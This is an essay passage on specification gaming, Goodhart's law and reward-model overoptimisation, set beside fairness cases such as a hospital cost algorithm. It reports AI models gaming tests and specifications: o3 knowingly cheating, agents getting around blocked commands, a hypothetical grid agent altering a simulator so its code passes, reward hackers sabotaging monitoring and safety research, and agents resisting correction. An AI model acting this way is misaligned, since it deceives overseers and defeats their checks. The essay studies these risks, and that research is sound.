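Models also game specifications outside programming. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight test settings, five of which involve no coding. In one, the model works in sales on the last day of the quarter and can't reach its quota with the valid sales available. Its emails offer opportunities to log invalid ones, such as a colleague's sale, which makes the test a small version of what happened at Wells Fargo. In most of the settings, every leading model tested gamed the specification at least sometimes. Grok 4 did so most often and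 the two Claude models least often. Training models to reason by reinforcement learning raised the rate. The researchers designed the settings so that cheating would take little skill, so the rates don't measure how often models cheat in ordinary work.

### Edge instantiation and the nearest unblocked strategy

In *Edge instantiation* (2016), Eliezer Yudkowsky tries to explain why such solutions are so often bizarre. He hypothesizes that the highest-scoring solution to a problem tends to lie at an extreme the designers never had in mind. His example comes from the story of the sorcerer's apprentice.

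Suppose someone tells an artificial agent to fill a cauldron, which takes four buckets of water. If the agent's score rises with the amount of water in contact with the inside of the cauldron, 4,000 buckets score higher than four, so the agent floods the workshop.

The designer might respond by capping the score, so that it is 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets and 0 otherwise. Extra water now earns nothing, but the agent can't be certain that the cauldron will stay full. If pouring four buckets and shutting down gives a 99.9% chance of success, the expected score is 0.999. Building helpers that keep refilling the cauldron, in case one breaks down or somebody removes water, might raise it to 0.9999, so an agent that maximises its expected score will build them.

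Yudkowsky credits Stuart Russell with the point that when an objective covers only some of the things people care about, optimising it tends to push the others to extreme values. For example, if an agent has 100 units of a resource to divide between A, which its score counts, and B, which its score ignores, every unit it moves from B to A raises the score. It scores highest by giving all 100 units to A, however much people value B. If A and B didn't compete for anything, the agent would have no reason to reduce B. The hypothesis is therefore most worrying for agents whose goals can always absorb more resources.

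Now suppose the designer forbids the agent to move more than 50 kilograms of material in total, about four full buckets. The agent uses its 50 kilograms to build small machines, which build more machines, which flood the workshop. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* defines this problem, called the nearest unblocked strategy, as follows: an AI under a new restriction will often pick a strategy as close as possible to the banned one, and perhaps just as dangerous. This happens because actions similar to the banned one usually score well for the same reason it did.

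A ban can work if the designer can list every alternative. In noughts and crosses, a designer who forbids the centre square can check that no other square serves the same purpose. The real world has too many similar options to check. Rogero reports a mild example from the developers of the Qwen models, who blocked some of the commands their coding agents used on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and found the agents trying to get around the block with other commands.

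Yudkowsky's argument has two premises of its own. The first is the orthogonality thesis, that an agent can be highly capable and still have almost any goal, so capability alone won't make it care what its designers meant. The second is that human values are too complicated to write down in full. If a short formula captured everything people want, the outcome that scored highest on it would be the best one.

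The o3 results fit the orthogonality thesis fairly well, since the model could report the user's intention and still planned to go against it. They fit the cauldron story less well. The agent in the story picks the action with the highest expected score, whereas METR notes that o3 received no reward for its scores in these tests and had probably learned to cheat during training. A habit of exploiting loopholes is a problem, but it doesn't show that a model will seize every resource it can to add a tenth of a percentage point to its chance of success.

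Some alignment researchers also doubt that any sensible developer would build a capable system by maximising a formula and adding bans as problems came up. Yudkowsky agrees that this would be a bad plan. The essay's alternatives are agents that care about everything people care about, agents that optimise only to a limited degree, and agents that avoid large effects on the world. In 2016 Yudkowsky regarded all three as unsolved problems. His larger worry is that weak systems may misbehave in ways that developers can easily patch, which could convince them that they know how to handle the stronger ones that follow.

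### From a faulty objective to catastrophe

An argument about extinction needs several further steps, which alignment writers don't always separate. In outline, it has five premises.

1. Imperfect objectives: the goals that capable AI systems pursue will differ from what people want. (Proxy failures support this directly.)
2. Stronger search: as systems improve, they will find actions that score well and are much worse for people. (Proxy failures give partial support.)
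3. Wider power to act: such systems will control enough money, machinery or computing for those actions to do damage on the largest scale. (This needs other grounds.)
4. Resistance to correction: people won't be able to stop or change the systems in time. (This mostly needs other grounds.)
5. Irreversible loss: humanity won't recover from the result. (This needs other grounds.)

All five have to hold. If someone gives each of them an 80% chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold, the whole argument has a probability of about 33%. At 50% each it has about 3%. Modest disagreements about each premise therefore add up to a large one about extinction. (AI could also cause a catastrophe by other routes, such as deliberate misuse, so neither figure would be a total estimate of the risk.)

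The evidence for the first premise is very strong, and fairness scholars supplied much of it. But the premise establishes little on its own, because nearly every measure in use is imperfect and most do no great damage, so much depends on the second premise. Krakovna and colleagues argue that a very good learning algorithm may exploit a slight error in its objective that a poorer algorithm would never find, so specifying the objective correctly becomes more important as algorithms improve. Rogero finds that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways, but that results are mixed on whether they cheat more often.

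The third premise is about what people will build and what they will let it control. The example of the boat going in circles provides no evidence about that. Amodei and colleagues pointed to a trend towards autonomy in 2016, and people who accept the premise usually cite commercial and military pressure to hand more decisions to AI. Fairness scholars, who have watched institutions give consequential decisions to tools that barely worked, may find this premise easier to believe than some of the others.

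People can be slow to correct a proxy even when nothing resists them. Goodhart noticed that authorities have their own reasons to overlook a manipulated target. The fourth premise usually makes a stronger claim, that the system itself has a reason to resist correction. A risk score does nothing to stop anyone from changing its label, but an agent with a goal has a reason to prevent changes to that goal, because after a change it would pursue something else and its present goal would go unmet. The agent needn't be conscious or dislike anyone for this reasoning to apply, but it must plan around its own future, which neither the hospital algorithm nor the boat did.

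Proxy failures might still contribute to the fourth premise through training. METR considers the cheating it observed fairly benign, because o3's output described it openly and the tricks were easy to spot. It is more concerned that training on a faulty score favours models that don't follow their developers' intentions, since models that do are unlikely to exploit the score. If developers then punish the cheating they detect, training may favour cheating they can't detect, and METR cites some experimental evidence of this.

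Rogero describes an Anthropic experiment in which models that learned to reward hack also became far more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Telling the models during training that hacking was allowed prevented this better than Anthropic's other remedies, but not completely. Because the spread from cheating to sabotage can be partly prevented, the experiment supports a weaker claim than the premise requires.

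To support the fifth premise, alignment writers have to argue that the first serious failure could leave no chance to try again, because a system that had taken control would prevent it. No documented proxy failure has come close to being irreversible. When the cost algorithm failed, there was still time to change the label.

Yudkowsky treats edge instantiation as a significant reason to expect disaster by default if developers' attitudes don't change. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed safety papers and found that the largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, a problem that matters whether or not this argument holds.

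### Fairness cases as early instances

Alignment writers often present the social harms of existing algorithms as the first signs of this larger problem. The best-known example is Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* (2020), whose introduction puts the COMPAS risk score alongside the boat in the lagoon. Christian treats both as examples of how hard it is to get a machine to do what people mean, then moves from fairness in current systems to the goals of more capable ones.

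In *Human Compatible*, Russell gives the example of a social media algorithm that recommends content to maximise clicks. It can succeed by learning what people like, or by gradually changing them so that their clicks are easier to predict, even if nobody at the company intends this. Russell suggests that people with extreme political views may be more predictable. Krakovna and colleagues describe a milder hypothetical case, in which a traffic system gets good ratings by nudging drivers towards destinations that are easy to reach.

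Russell's example suits the alignment argument better than COMPAS does, because a recommender acts on people repeatedly and learns from the results. It is less certain that recommenders change people in this way. The Facebook and Instagram experiments found no significant effect on polarisation within three months. Russell could reply that the process is slower, but his example would then be a hypothesis about present systems rather than a documented early instance.

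Rogero goes further and counts a medical classifier as a reward hacker. Researchers had trained it to detect pneumonia in chest scans, but it partly learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, because some hospitals had more pneumonia than others. It did much worse on scans from unfamiliar hospitals. This fault was serious, but it differed from the hospital cost algorithm's, and calling both reward hacking hides the difference. The pneumonia classifier used an unreliable shortcut to predict a suitable label, while the cost algorithm predicted its label well, but that label was the wrong thing to predict. A developer would fix the first with more varied data and the second with a new label.

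The alignment explanation also tends to leave out who gets hurt. The boat race has one designer with one intention, which the agent thwarts. In the hospital study, the harm was a difference between two groups of patients, so measuring how well the algorithm served patients on average would have missed it. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, object in particular to the assumption that designers mean well.

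That assumption matters a lot for Russell's example. Clicks are a poor proxy for what users value, but they may be a good proxy for advertising revenue. If revenue is the company's target, its recommender is doing roughly what the company wants, and aligning it better with the designer's intentions wouldn't help users.

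## Does a flawed proxy do more harm as optimisation gets stronger?

The cost algorithm did harm simply by ranking patients, without a clever optimiser. The alignment argument, by contrast, depends on a proxy working tolerably under light pressure but becoming dangerous under heavy pressure. Pressure here means how hard a person or system pushes for high scores. An employer who interviews the top half of applicants applies little pressure, while a program that writes 60,000 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one applies a lot. The effect of extra pressure on the target depends mostly on the kind of error in the proxy.

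### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort these failures into four kinds.

| Kind | How the proxy fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also means choosing lucky errors | The pupil with the top mark is usually both able and lucky |
| Extremal | Very high scores lie where the old relationship no longer holds | A wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for |
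| Causal | Acting on the proxy breaks its link with the target | A teacher changes pupils' grades, which teaches them nothing |
| Adversarial | Someone with other aims exploits the proxy | In a story about colonial India, people paid for dead cobras start breeding them |

Regressional failure affects every imperfect measure, but it is mild. High scorers do less well than you would expect from their scores, though still better than people picked at random. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional failure to interpolation and extremal failure to extrapolation. A statistician who knows how noisy a measure is can discount the high scores in advance. Extremal failure is harder to anticipate because the system behaves differently outside the familiar range.

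Both communities use this list. Thomas and Uminsky summarise all four kinds for an ethics audience in *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020).

The hospital case most closely matches a subtype that Manheim and Garrabrant call an "ignored additional cause", in which several things affect the measure but only some of them relate to the goal. Medical spending, for instance, depends on access to care as well as illness.

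The match is poor in other ways. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as optimisation causing the relationship between proxy and goal to collapse. But cost already understated Black patients' needs before any hospital set a cut-off, and the relationship didn't collapse at the top of the ranking, where patients of both races had far more chronic conditions than average. Their model of regressional failure also assumes that the noise favours nobody, whereas the error in the cost score disadvantaged Black patients.

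### A steady bias under stricter selection

An invented example shows how stronger optimisation affects this kind of bias. Groups A and B have the same normal (bell-shaped) distribution of medical need. The score equals need in group A but is 0.3 standard deviations too low for everyone in group B, because the health system spends less on them. The hospital applies one cut-off to both groups. The table gives need in standard deviations above the average.

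| Cut-off, as a share of group A | Share of group B selected | B's rate relative to A's | Average need of those selected, A | Average need of those selected, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 38.2% | 76% | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Top 3% | 1.46% | 49% | 2.27 | 2.53 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.035% | 35% | 3.37 | 3.65 |

As the hospital becomes more selective, group B's chance of a place falls from about three-quarters of group A's to about a third. But the average need of the people selected rises at every step in both groups. A hospital that checked only whether it was reaching sicker patients would therefore conclude that the score worked well.

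The bias in the score doesn't change with the cut-off. A patient in group B always has to be 0.3 standard deviations sicker than a patient in group A to get in. Group B's relative rate falls because a bell curve thins out faster further from the middle, so the same shift removes a larger share of the people who remain. If scores had an exponential tail, which thins out more slowly, group B's relative rate would stay at about 74% at every high cut-off.

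Stricter selection makes the unfairness worse in relative terms while affecting fewer people. At the top-50% cut-off, about 12 in every 100 members of group B miss a place they would have had under an unbiased score, compared with fewer than 1 in 1,000 at the strictest cut-off. For a programme with few places, the relative figure probably matters more, since it shows who gets them.

### When harder selection stops helping

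In that example, the target kept improving under any amount of pressure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out when this stops being true. Their model is M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy between them. They first assume that the discrepancy is independent of the goal, so knowing how good an option is doesn't help predict the error in its score. They then select the top fraction of options by M and ask whether M still tracks G among those.

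If the goal and the discrepancy are both normally distributed, the correlation between the measure and the goal among the selected options shrinks towards zero as selection gets stronger, but very slowly. A correlation of 0.9 over all options falls to about 0.54 among the top 1% and 0.43 among the top 0.01%. The measure becomes less useful for ranking the selected options, but their average goal value still rises, from 2.4 standard deviations above the mean in the top 1% to 3.6 in the top 0.01%.

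The result is different when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that an enormous value occurs every so often, as with the sizes of financial losses. When selection is very strict, an option most likely passes because of one freak error, whatever its real quality. In one version of the model, the goal value lies between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution. As selection gets stricter, the average goal value of the selected options rises at first, then drops sharply and ends up where it would have been with no selection.

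El-Mhamdi and Hoang use the heavy-tailed case to derive a rough limit on how selective one can safely be. If ρ is the overall correlation between measure and goal, the selected fraction shouldn't be smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1). With a correlation of 0.9, that means selecting at least the top 49%, and with 0.99, at least the top 14%. Selecting only the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995, which few measures in social policy come close to.

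These limits apply only to some heavy-tailed errors. With normal errors and a correlation of 0.99, the corresponding rule would allow selecting about one option in 50 billion before the correlation weakens much. If the goal is also heavy-tailed, some of the extreme scores belong to options that really are exceptional. In one such example, the harm began only at about one in four million, although the simple limit was one in 256. So nobody can tell from a correlation alone how much optimisation a proxy can withstand.

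The harm is also limited if the proxy's error is independent of the goal. A better option is then always at least as likely as a worse one to score above the threshold for selection, so selecting by the proxy can't do worse on average than choosing at random, though all the effort put into optimisation can still be wasted.

#### When the errors depend on the goal

Stronger optimisation can do unlimited harm when the worst options have the largest errors. For example, if only fraudulent funds report spectacular returns, an investor who picks the fund with the highest reported return will pick a fraud. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that in an extreme case of this kind, stricter selection lowers the average value of the goal without limit. This can happen even when the error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every level of the goal.

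In a follow-up, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption that goal and error are independent and study two cases. In the first, goal and error are both normal and the goal varies more than the error. The average goal then still rises without limit, even if the two are correlated. They call this benign because optimising the measure still raises the goal, although the measure loses its correlation with the goal. In the second case, the error is heavy-tailed and large errors go with low values of the goal, so selection drives the goal down to its minimum.

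However, they also found that within their second case, the goal falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. How the error is related to the goal can therefore matter as much as how large the error sometimes gets.

A system that changes the people it serves can create such a link. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender whose users get hooked on what it has already shown them. They sampled 100,000 versions of the algorithm and scored each with a measure that underestimated this effect. The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal, users' real satisfaction. But the version that scored highest on the measure scored 986 for real satisfaction, while the most satisfying version scored 56,539. The researchers consider the simulation too simple to be compelling evidence about real recommenders.

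Most of this theory treats optimisation as choosing from a fixed set of options, but a recommender also acts on the world. In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi call causality a central question for attempts to make the law precise.

### Objectives that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a system that acts. Their robot can move resources from one use to another, and its objective counts only some of the attributes of the world that a person cares about. It is a formal version of the worry behind edge instantiation, that an optimiser pushes whatever its objective omits to an extreme. They prove that the robot will eventually make the person as badly off as you like, under these conditions:

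- The person's utility (how good the person considers the state of the world) increases with every attribute.
- Resources are limited, so raising one attribute indefinitely means lowering another.
- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level of utility u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact, meaning closed and bounded.)
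- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.
- The objective never changes, and the robot optimises it all the way.

More exactly, for any level of utility u and any omitted attribute, there is some bound B such that if the attribute can fall below B, utility ends up at u or lower. This holds for any algorithm the robot uses and any set of attributes the designer includes, as long as at least one is missing. The third condition is also necessary, because without it a robot could fully optimise some incomplete objective without driving utility down.

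Their own example shows how much depends on the fourth condition. A recommender affects advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement quality, and no attribute can go below zero, the optimiser sets those two to about 7.1 each and the others to zero, for a utility of about 14.

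People lose nearly a third of the available value, and diversity and well-being vanish, but the loss stops there. The unlimited losses in the theorem come from assuming that something people care about can keep getting worse. That assumption is reasonable for a climate or a food supply, but less so for a care programme, where the worst result of a bad score is that every place goes to the wrong patient.

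Disaster is also no longer guaranteed if the person can revise the objective at regular intervals. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that well-chosen revisions lead to steady improvement, as long as the robot doesn't waste resources, change the world faster than the person can react, or interfere with the revisions. The last condition is closely related to the premise about resistance to correction in the argument for extinction, and the theorem doesn't establish whether real systems will meet it.

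### Overoptimisation in experiments

The theory does not establish what errors in real proxies are like. The main evidence comes from reward models, which developers use to train chatbots. A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, then scores new answers as a proxy for what people would prefer. Training pushes the chatbot towards high scores.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of what happens as optimisation pressure increases. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) replaced human judges and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers then trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, mostly on 90,000 of those pairs. This let them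 optimise the proxy score while tracking the gold score.

They applied pressure in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. For each method they measured d, the square root of a standard statistical distance (the Kullback–Leibler, or KL, divergence) between the answers of the original model and those of the optimised one. The gold score R, starting from zero, followed these curves:

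Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

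The gold score would have kept rising if the proxy's only fault had been independent, normally distributed noise, so Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal failure. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding longer answers after extra length has stopped helping.

Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more data, held up better under optimisation. More surprisingly, a larger language model didn't exploit the proxy more. Gold scores for models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This counts somewhat against the idea that a more capable system will automatically do more damage with the same faulty objective. But Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes, and neither model could deliberately manipulate its proxy.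 They warn that their curves may not apply to models that can.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that train directly on people's choices, with no separate reward model, and fitted the reinforcement learning curve to them.

#### What the errors look like

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked whether heavy-tailed errors cause the harm. Developers usually penalise a chatbot for drifting too far from the original model, hoping to limit the damage from a faulty score. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail completely if the score's errors are heavy-tailed. A chatbot could then earn a huge average score by occasionally giving a vastly overrated answer, with almost no drift and no real improvement. If the errors are light-tailed and independent, relaxing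 the penalty keeps improving the chatbot.

They then examined two publicly available reward models. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text with extremely high scores but found only modest scores.

But light-tailed, independent errors can't explain why gold scores fell in the earlier experiments. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors aren't independent, and that people tend to dislike text that scores higher than it deserves. OpenAI's reward models may also have had heavier tails than the public ones. If the first explanation is right, optimising against the reward models can push the target below its starting point.

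#### Results from 2026

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much optimisation pressure a given amount of feedback can support. Under their scaling law, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model (not the earlier measure M) and K is the permitted KL divergence. More pressure helps until K reaches about log M. Beyond that, it brings no further gain and increases the risk of overoptimisation.

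They tested the part of the law about data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, log M explained 99.0%, and a straight line explained only 57%. The first two fit almost equally well, and under both, feedback has steeply diminishing returns. In the simplest form of the law, squaring the number of comparisons raises the achievable gain by only about 41%.

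Developers can also keep repairing the proxy during training. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), researchers trained a reward model to predict only a more expert model's numerical scores. In every round, reinforcement learning overoptimised this proxy within 200 steps. New feedback corrected it each time, but only temporarily. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written comments was significantly more robust.

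The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeated retraining slows overoptimisation but helps less each time. Gao and colleagues had predicted similar diminishing returns. In their formula, splitting the same total distance d into k rounds of retraining adds βd log k to the gold score, so going from 1 round to 10 helps as much as going from 10 to 100.

### A theorem about catastrophe

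In all these experiments, the harm from too much optimisation pressure was that a chatbot gave worse answers. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) noted that several formal papers on Goodhart's law don't address which models could be informative about an extinction-level version of it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) come closer to that question in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They accept that most known reward hacking is benign and look for conditions under which it wouldn't be.

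Their agent knows its environment and picks whatever plan scores best on a fixed proxy that rewards only outcomes. They define a catastrophe as a result below a safety threshold, which is no higher than what an agent that knew nothing could achieve. In their example, a coding agent runs software for a power grid and is rewarded for fewer outages. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. This creates a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. An agent acting at random would probably never get any code accepted.

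Marklund and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much information about people's wishes the proxy must contain to be safe. The limit is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes needed in case the agent can't reach some of them. For the coding agent, they suggest this could mean millions or billions of terabytes. They also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law, which says that if an agent's capability is limited enough, optimising some imperfect proxy is better than not optimising at all. Their curve therefore rises and then falls like the experimental ones, but it ends in catastrophe when capability is high.

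The weakest part is the assumption that the values of different outcomes are independent. If they are, an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about whether the next one is. Marklund and colleagues also consider outcomes that come in clusters of equal value and argue that this hardly helps. But their argument assumes that an agent has no better chance of reaching a cluster than of reaching a single outcome within it, when reaching any one of many outcomes is usually much easier than reaching a particular one. Language models also learn a lot from human writing about which outcomes people would hate. The theorem describes the danger precisely but does not establish that real systems meet its conditions.

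### What turns a steady bias into a growing one

Stronger optimisation of a flawed proxy isn't enough by itself to make outcomes worse overall. If the errors are normally distributed, a biased score can treat one group increasingly worse than another while still improving outcomes for the average person. The target itself declines only if the highest scores come mostly from error. For it to fall below where it started, the errors must also favour bad options, or the optimiser must gain points by taking resources from things its objective ignores. Both become more likely when the optimiser can reach situations in which nobody has checked the proxy. The damage then continues until someone corrects the proxy.

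The hospital algorithm met few of these conditions. It ranked a fixed list of patients for a limited number of places and couldn't generate new cases with extreme scores. Its bias could still have grown without a sophisticated optimiser if the hospital kept using the score. Patients who miss the programme get less primary care, so they may cost less the following year and receive a lower score again. Obermeyer and colleagues didn't test for this feedback loop.

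An AI agent with broad powers could meet all the conditions at once, since it searches widely, acts on the world and can sometimes alter the test it has to pass. The reward-model experiments show that the decline does happen, at least for chatbots. The size of the decline for such an agent would depend on how bad its highest-scoring options are and how quickly people can intervene, and reward-model curves don't measure either of these.

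## Who is responsible for a bad proxy, and what would fix it?

The damage a bad proxy does depends partly on whether anyone corrects it, which depends on who chose it and who suffers from it. In many alignment examples, a well-meaning designer fails to state the goal and would gladly fix the system on seeing the result. Fairness scholars more often describe an organisation that picks a measure that suits it, while other people are harmed.

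In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) describe two kinds of alignment failure. In their first example, Ted builds software to screen job applicants and leaves out race to avoid bias, but the software picks up on names, addresses and schools that correlate with race. They call this a failure of direct alignment, because the system doesn't do what its operator wants. In the second, Mark builds a recommender to maximise engagement on a social network and keeps using it after learning that it is making users far more polarised. The recommender does what Mark wants but fails at social alignment, which takes into account the welfare of everyone the system affects. Better engineering would help Ted, but protecting Mark's users requires rules that Mark has to follow.

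In another version, Mark is dismayed by what the recommender does, and the failure becomes one of direct alignment. So the same software can reflect an honest mistake or a self-serving choice, depending only on what the operator wanted, which outsiders can't observe. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, warns that people can call almost any harm "unintended" afterwards unless someone states the intention in advance. A company's response once it knows about the harm is probably better evidence of what it wanted.

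Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues (2018), in *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions*, object that safety researchers who treat harms as accidents of poor design overlook the possibility that the choices "may in fact be intentional". In their example, Uber matches drivers with riders to maximise profit and minimise wages, so low wages are part of the objective. They also describe companies that want to fix a problem and can't. Pokémon Go, an outdoor phone game, placed fewer creatures in rural areas and majority-Black neighbourhoods because of gaps in its map data, and its developer struggled to correct this.

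### Safety categories and real accidents

In a 2020 workshop paper, which they posted online in 2024, Raji and Dobbe checked the honest-mistake account against real cases. They took three problem categories from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, found a case that seemed to match each, and asked what the category left out.

Safe exploration means limiting the harm a system does while it learns. They matched it with two fatal crashes involving cars from companies that used public roads to improve their driving software. In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry near Williston, Florida, after failing to distinguish the trailer's white side from the sky. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona, while its operator was looking at a phone.

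Both companies had a safeguard on paper. The Tesla driver could override the software, but Tesla's design let drivers rely on Autopilot too much. Uber's managers could review how their operators behaved, but they rarely did. According to Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the US National Transportation Safety Board named the operator's conduct as the probable cause of the Uber crash and Uber's failings as contributing factors. Raji and Dobbe therefore go slightly too far when they write that the board gave Uber's "inadequate safety culture" as the official cause.

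Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising a system when it is impractical to check the real objective often. Raji and Dobbe's example is a cancer adviser based on IBM's Watson, on which the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years. Because privacy law prevented access to patient records, the system learned from medical guidelines and journal articles as a proxy for clinical experience. Its advice was often too general to be useful, and the project ended before any doctor trusted it enough to use it on patients.

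Watson was also slow to adapt. In 2018, American regulators approved a cancer drug on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's predictions. M. D. Anderson had already dropped the project, so this can't be why it failed. IBM had more success in genomics, where the data are consistent and plentiful.

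Raji and Dobbe chose Netflix as their example of side effects. The company had released customers' viewing records for a contest to improve its recommendations. Customers sued over privacy, and Netflix cancelled a follow-up contest. Raji and Dobbe doubt that it would have done so without a law on the customers' side. They argue that the people who control a system sometimes knowingly set its priorities against the interests of people with less power, so safety research shouldn't assume that designers mean well.

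They conclude that safety researchers should study how engineers build and maintain systems, as well as the design on paper, and should test their categories against real cases. They also conclude that researchers should consider everyone a system affects, instead of asking only whether it did what its designers intended.

The case for all three is good, although some of the examples fit loosely. Neither car crashed because it was experimenting, for instance. The examples support the objection about motives less than the other points, because only Netflix involves a clear conflict between a company and the people it harmed. The crashes and the Watson project look more like carelessness and overconfidence.

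### Lessons from older disasters

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) look for the causes of such carelessness in earlier disasters and list six lessons they think AI companies have not learned. The title adapts Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which attacked the car industry for blaming crashes on drivers and roads. Abigail Jacobs, one of the four authors, also co-wrote *Measurement and Fairness*.

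| Lesson | Earlier case | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations underestimate risk | NASA lost sight of the safe launch temperature for the Challenger shuttle | Companies treat benchmark scores as proof of safety |
| Incentives override safety | Boeing cut back safety work on the 737 MAX under business pressure | Safety reviewers can't veto a release |
| Constant rush uses up safety margins | Soviet leaders hurried nuclear construction before Chernobyl | Companies race to release models |
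| Nobody wants bad news | Silicon Valley Bank changed its risk model after a stress test revealed a danger | Companies sideline research on harms |
| Safe parts don't guarantee a safe whole | Chernobyl's operators said they had followed procedure | Companies rely on filters around a model |
| Blame moves down to operators | The pilots took the blame for the crash of Air France 447 | A "human in the loop" takes the blame |

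The Uber crash also fits the last row, since prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide. Kroll and colleagues use the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they could barely control.

Dobbe repeats the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's maxim, "Blame is the enemy of safety", arguing that workers who fear blame hide problems. This is compatible with demands to hold AI companies responsible, because a company can protect an engineer who reports a fault and still pay the people the fault injured.

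Kroll and colleagues reject talk of existential risk from AI, partly because they think it draws attention away from how real systems fail. They also think older ideas about safety still apply to AI. They are probably right about organisations, since a rushed laboratory can ignore a warning as easily as a rushed space agency. The comparison is weaker for the technology, because the rubber seal that failed on Challenger would behave the same way in a test as in a launch, while a model that can recognise a test might behave differently during one.

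Their evidence also has a gap. They chose cases that ended in disaster, so they can't show how often rushed or secretive organisations avoid it. They acknowledge that there is little research on whether their field's favourite remedies, such as standard documentation for models and data sets, make anyone safer.

### Why the hospital algorithm fits neither account

Kroll and colleagues use the hospital cost algorithm as an example of underestimated risk. They say its developers were "explicitly concerned with the risk of bias" but failed to see that their proxy hid it. This is close to the honest-mistake account, which some facts support. Obermeyer and colleagues call the bias inadvertent, and the manufacturer helped test a new label that removed 84% of the excess illness.

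But Obermeyer and colleagues call the cost label a reasonable choice, because the care programmes exist partly to save money. When the study came out, UnitedHealth, whose Optum division sells the software, said the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do" (quoted in Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm*). Hospitals had a use for cost predictions because new contracts with insurers made them bear some of the financial risk of expensive patients.

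The study's own experiments roughly separate the two accounts. Suppose a hospital wanted only to save money by preventing emergencies. Predicting total cost would still have been a mistake, because the patients it selected accounted for 18.7% of avoidable costs, while those selected by predicting avoidable costs directly accounted for 21.5%. Switching to avoidable costs would also have raised the share of Black patients in the top group from 14.1% to 21.0%. Predicting chronic conditions would have raised that share to 26.7%, but the patients selected would have accounted for only 18.2% of avoidable costs, so a hospital that cared only about money would have had no reason to go that far.

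On these figures, a little over half of the difference comes from an honest mistake and the rest from a conflict of interest. The split is approximate, since real hospitals also care about health, but it shows why goodwill might fix only part of a bad proxy.

Benjamin writes that such inequity persists because the people who design and adopt these tools are "not thinking carefully about systemic racism". On her account, this can happen without a mistake about the goal or a selfish motive, and people can be responsible for harm they never intended if they should have looked for it.

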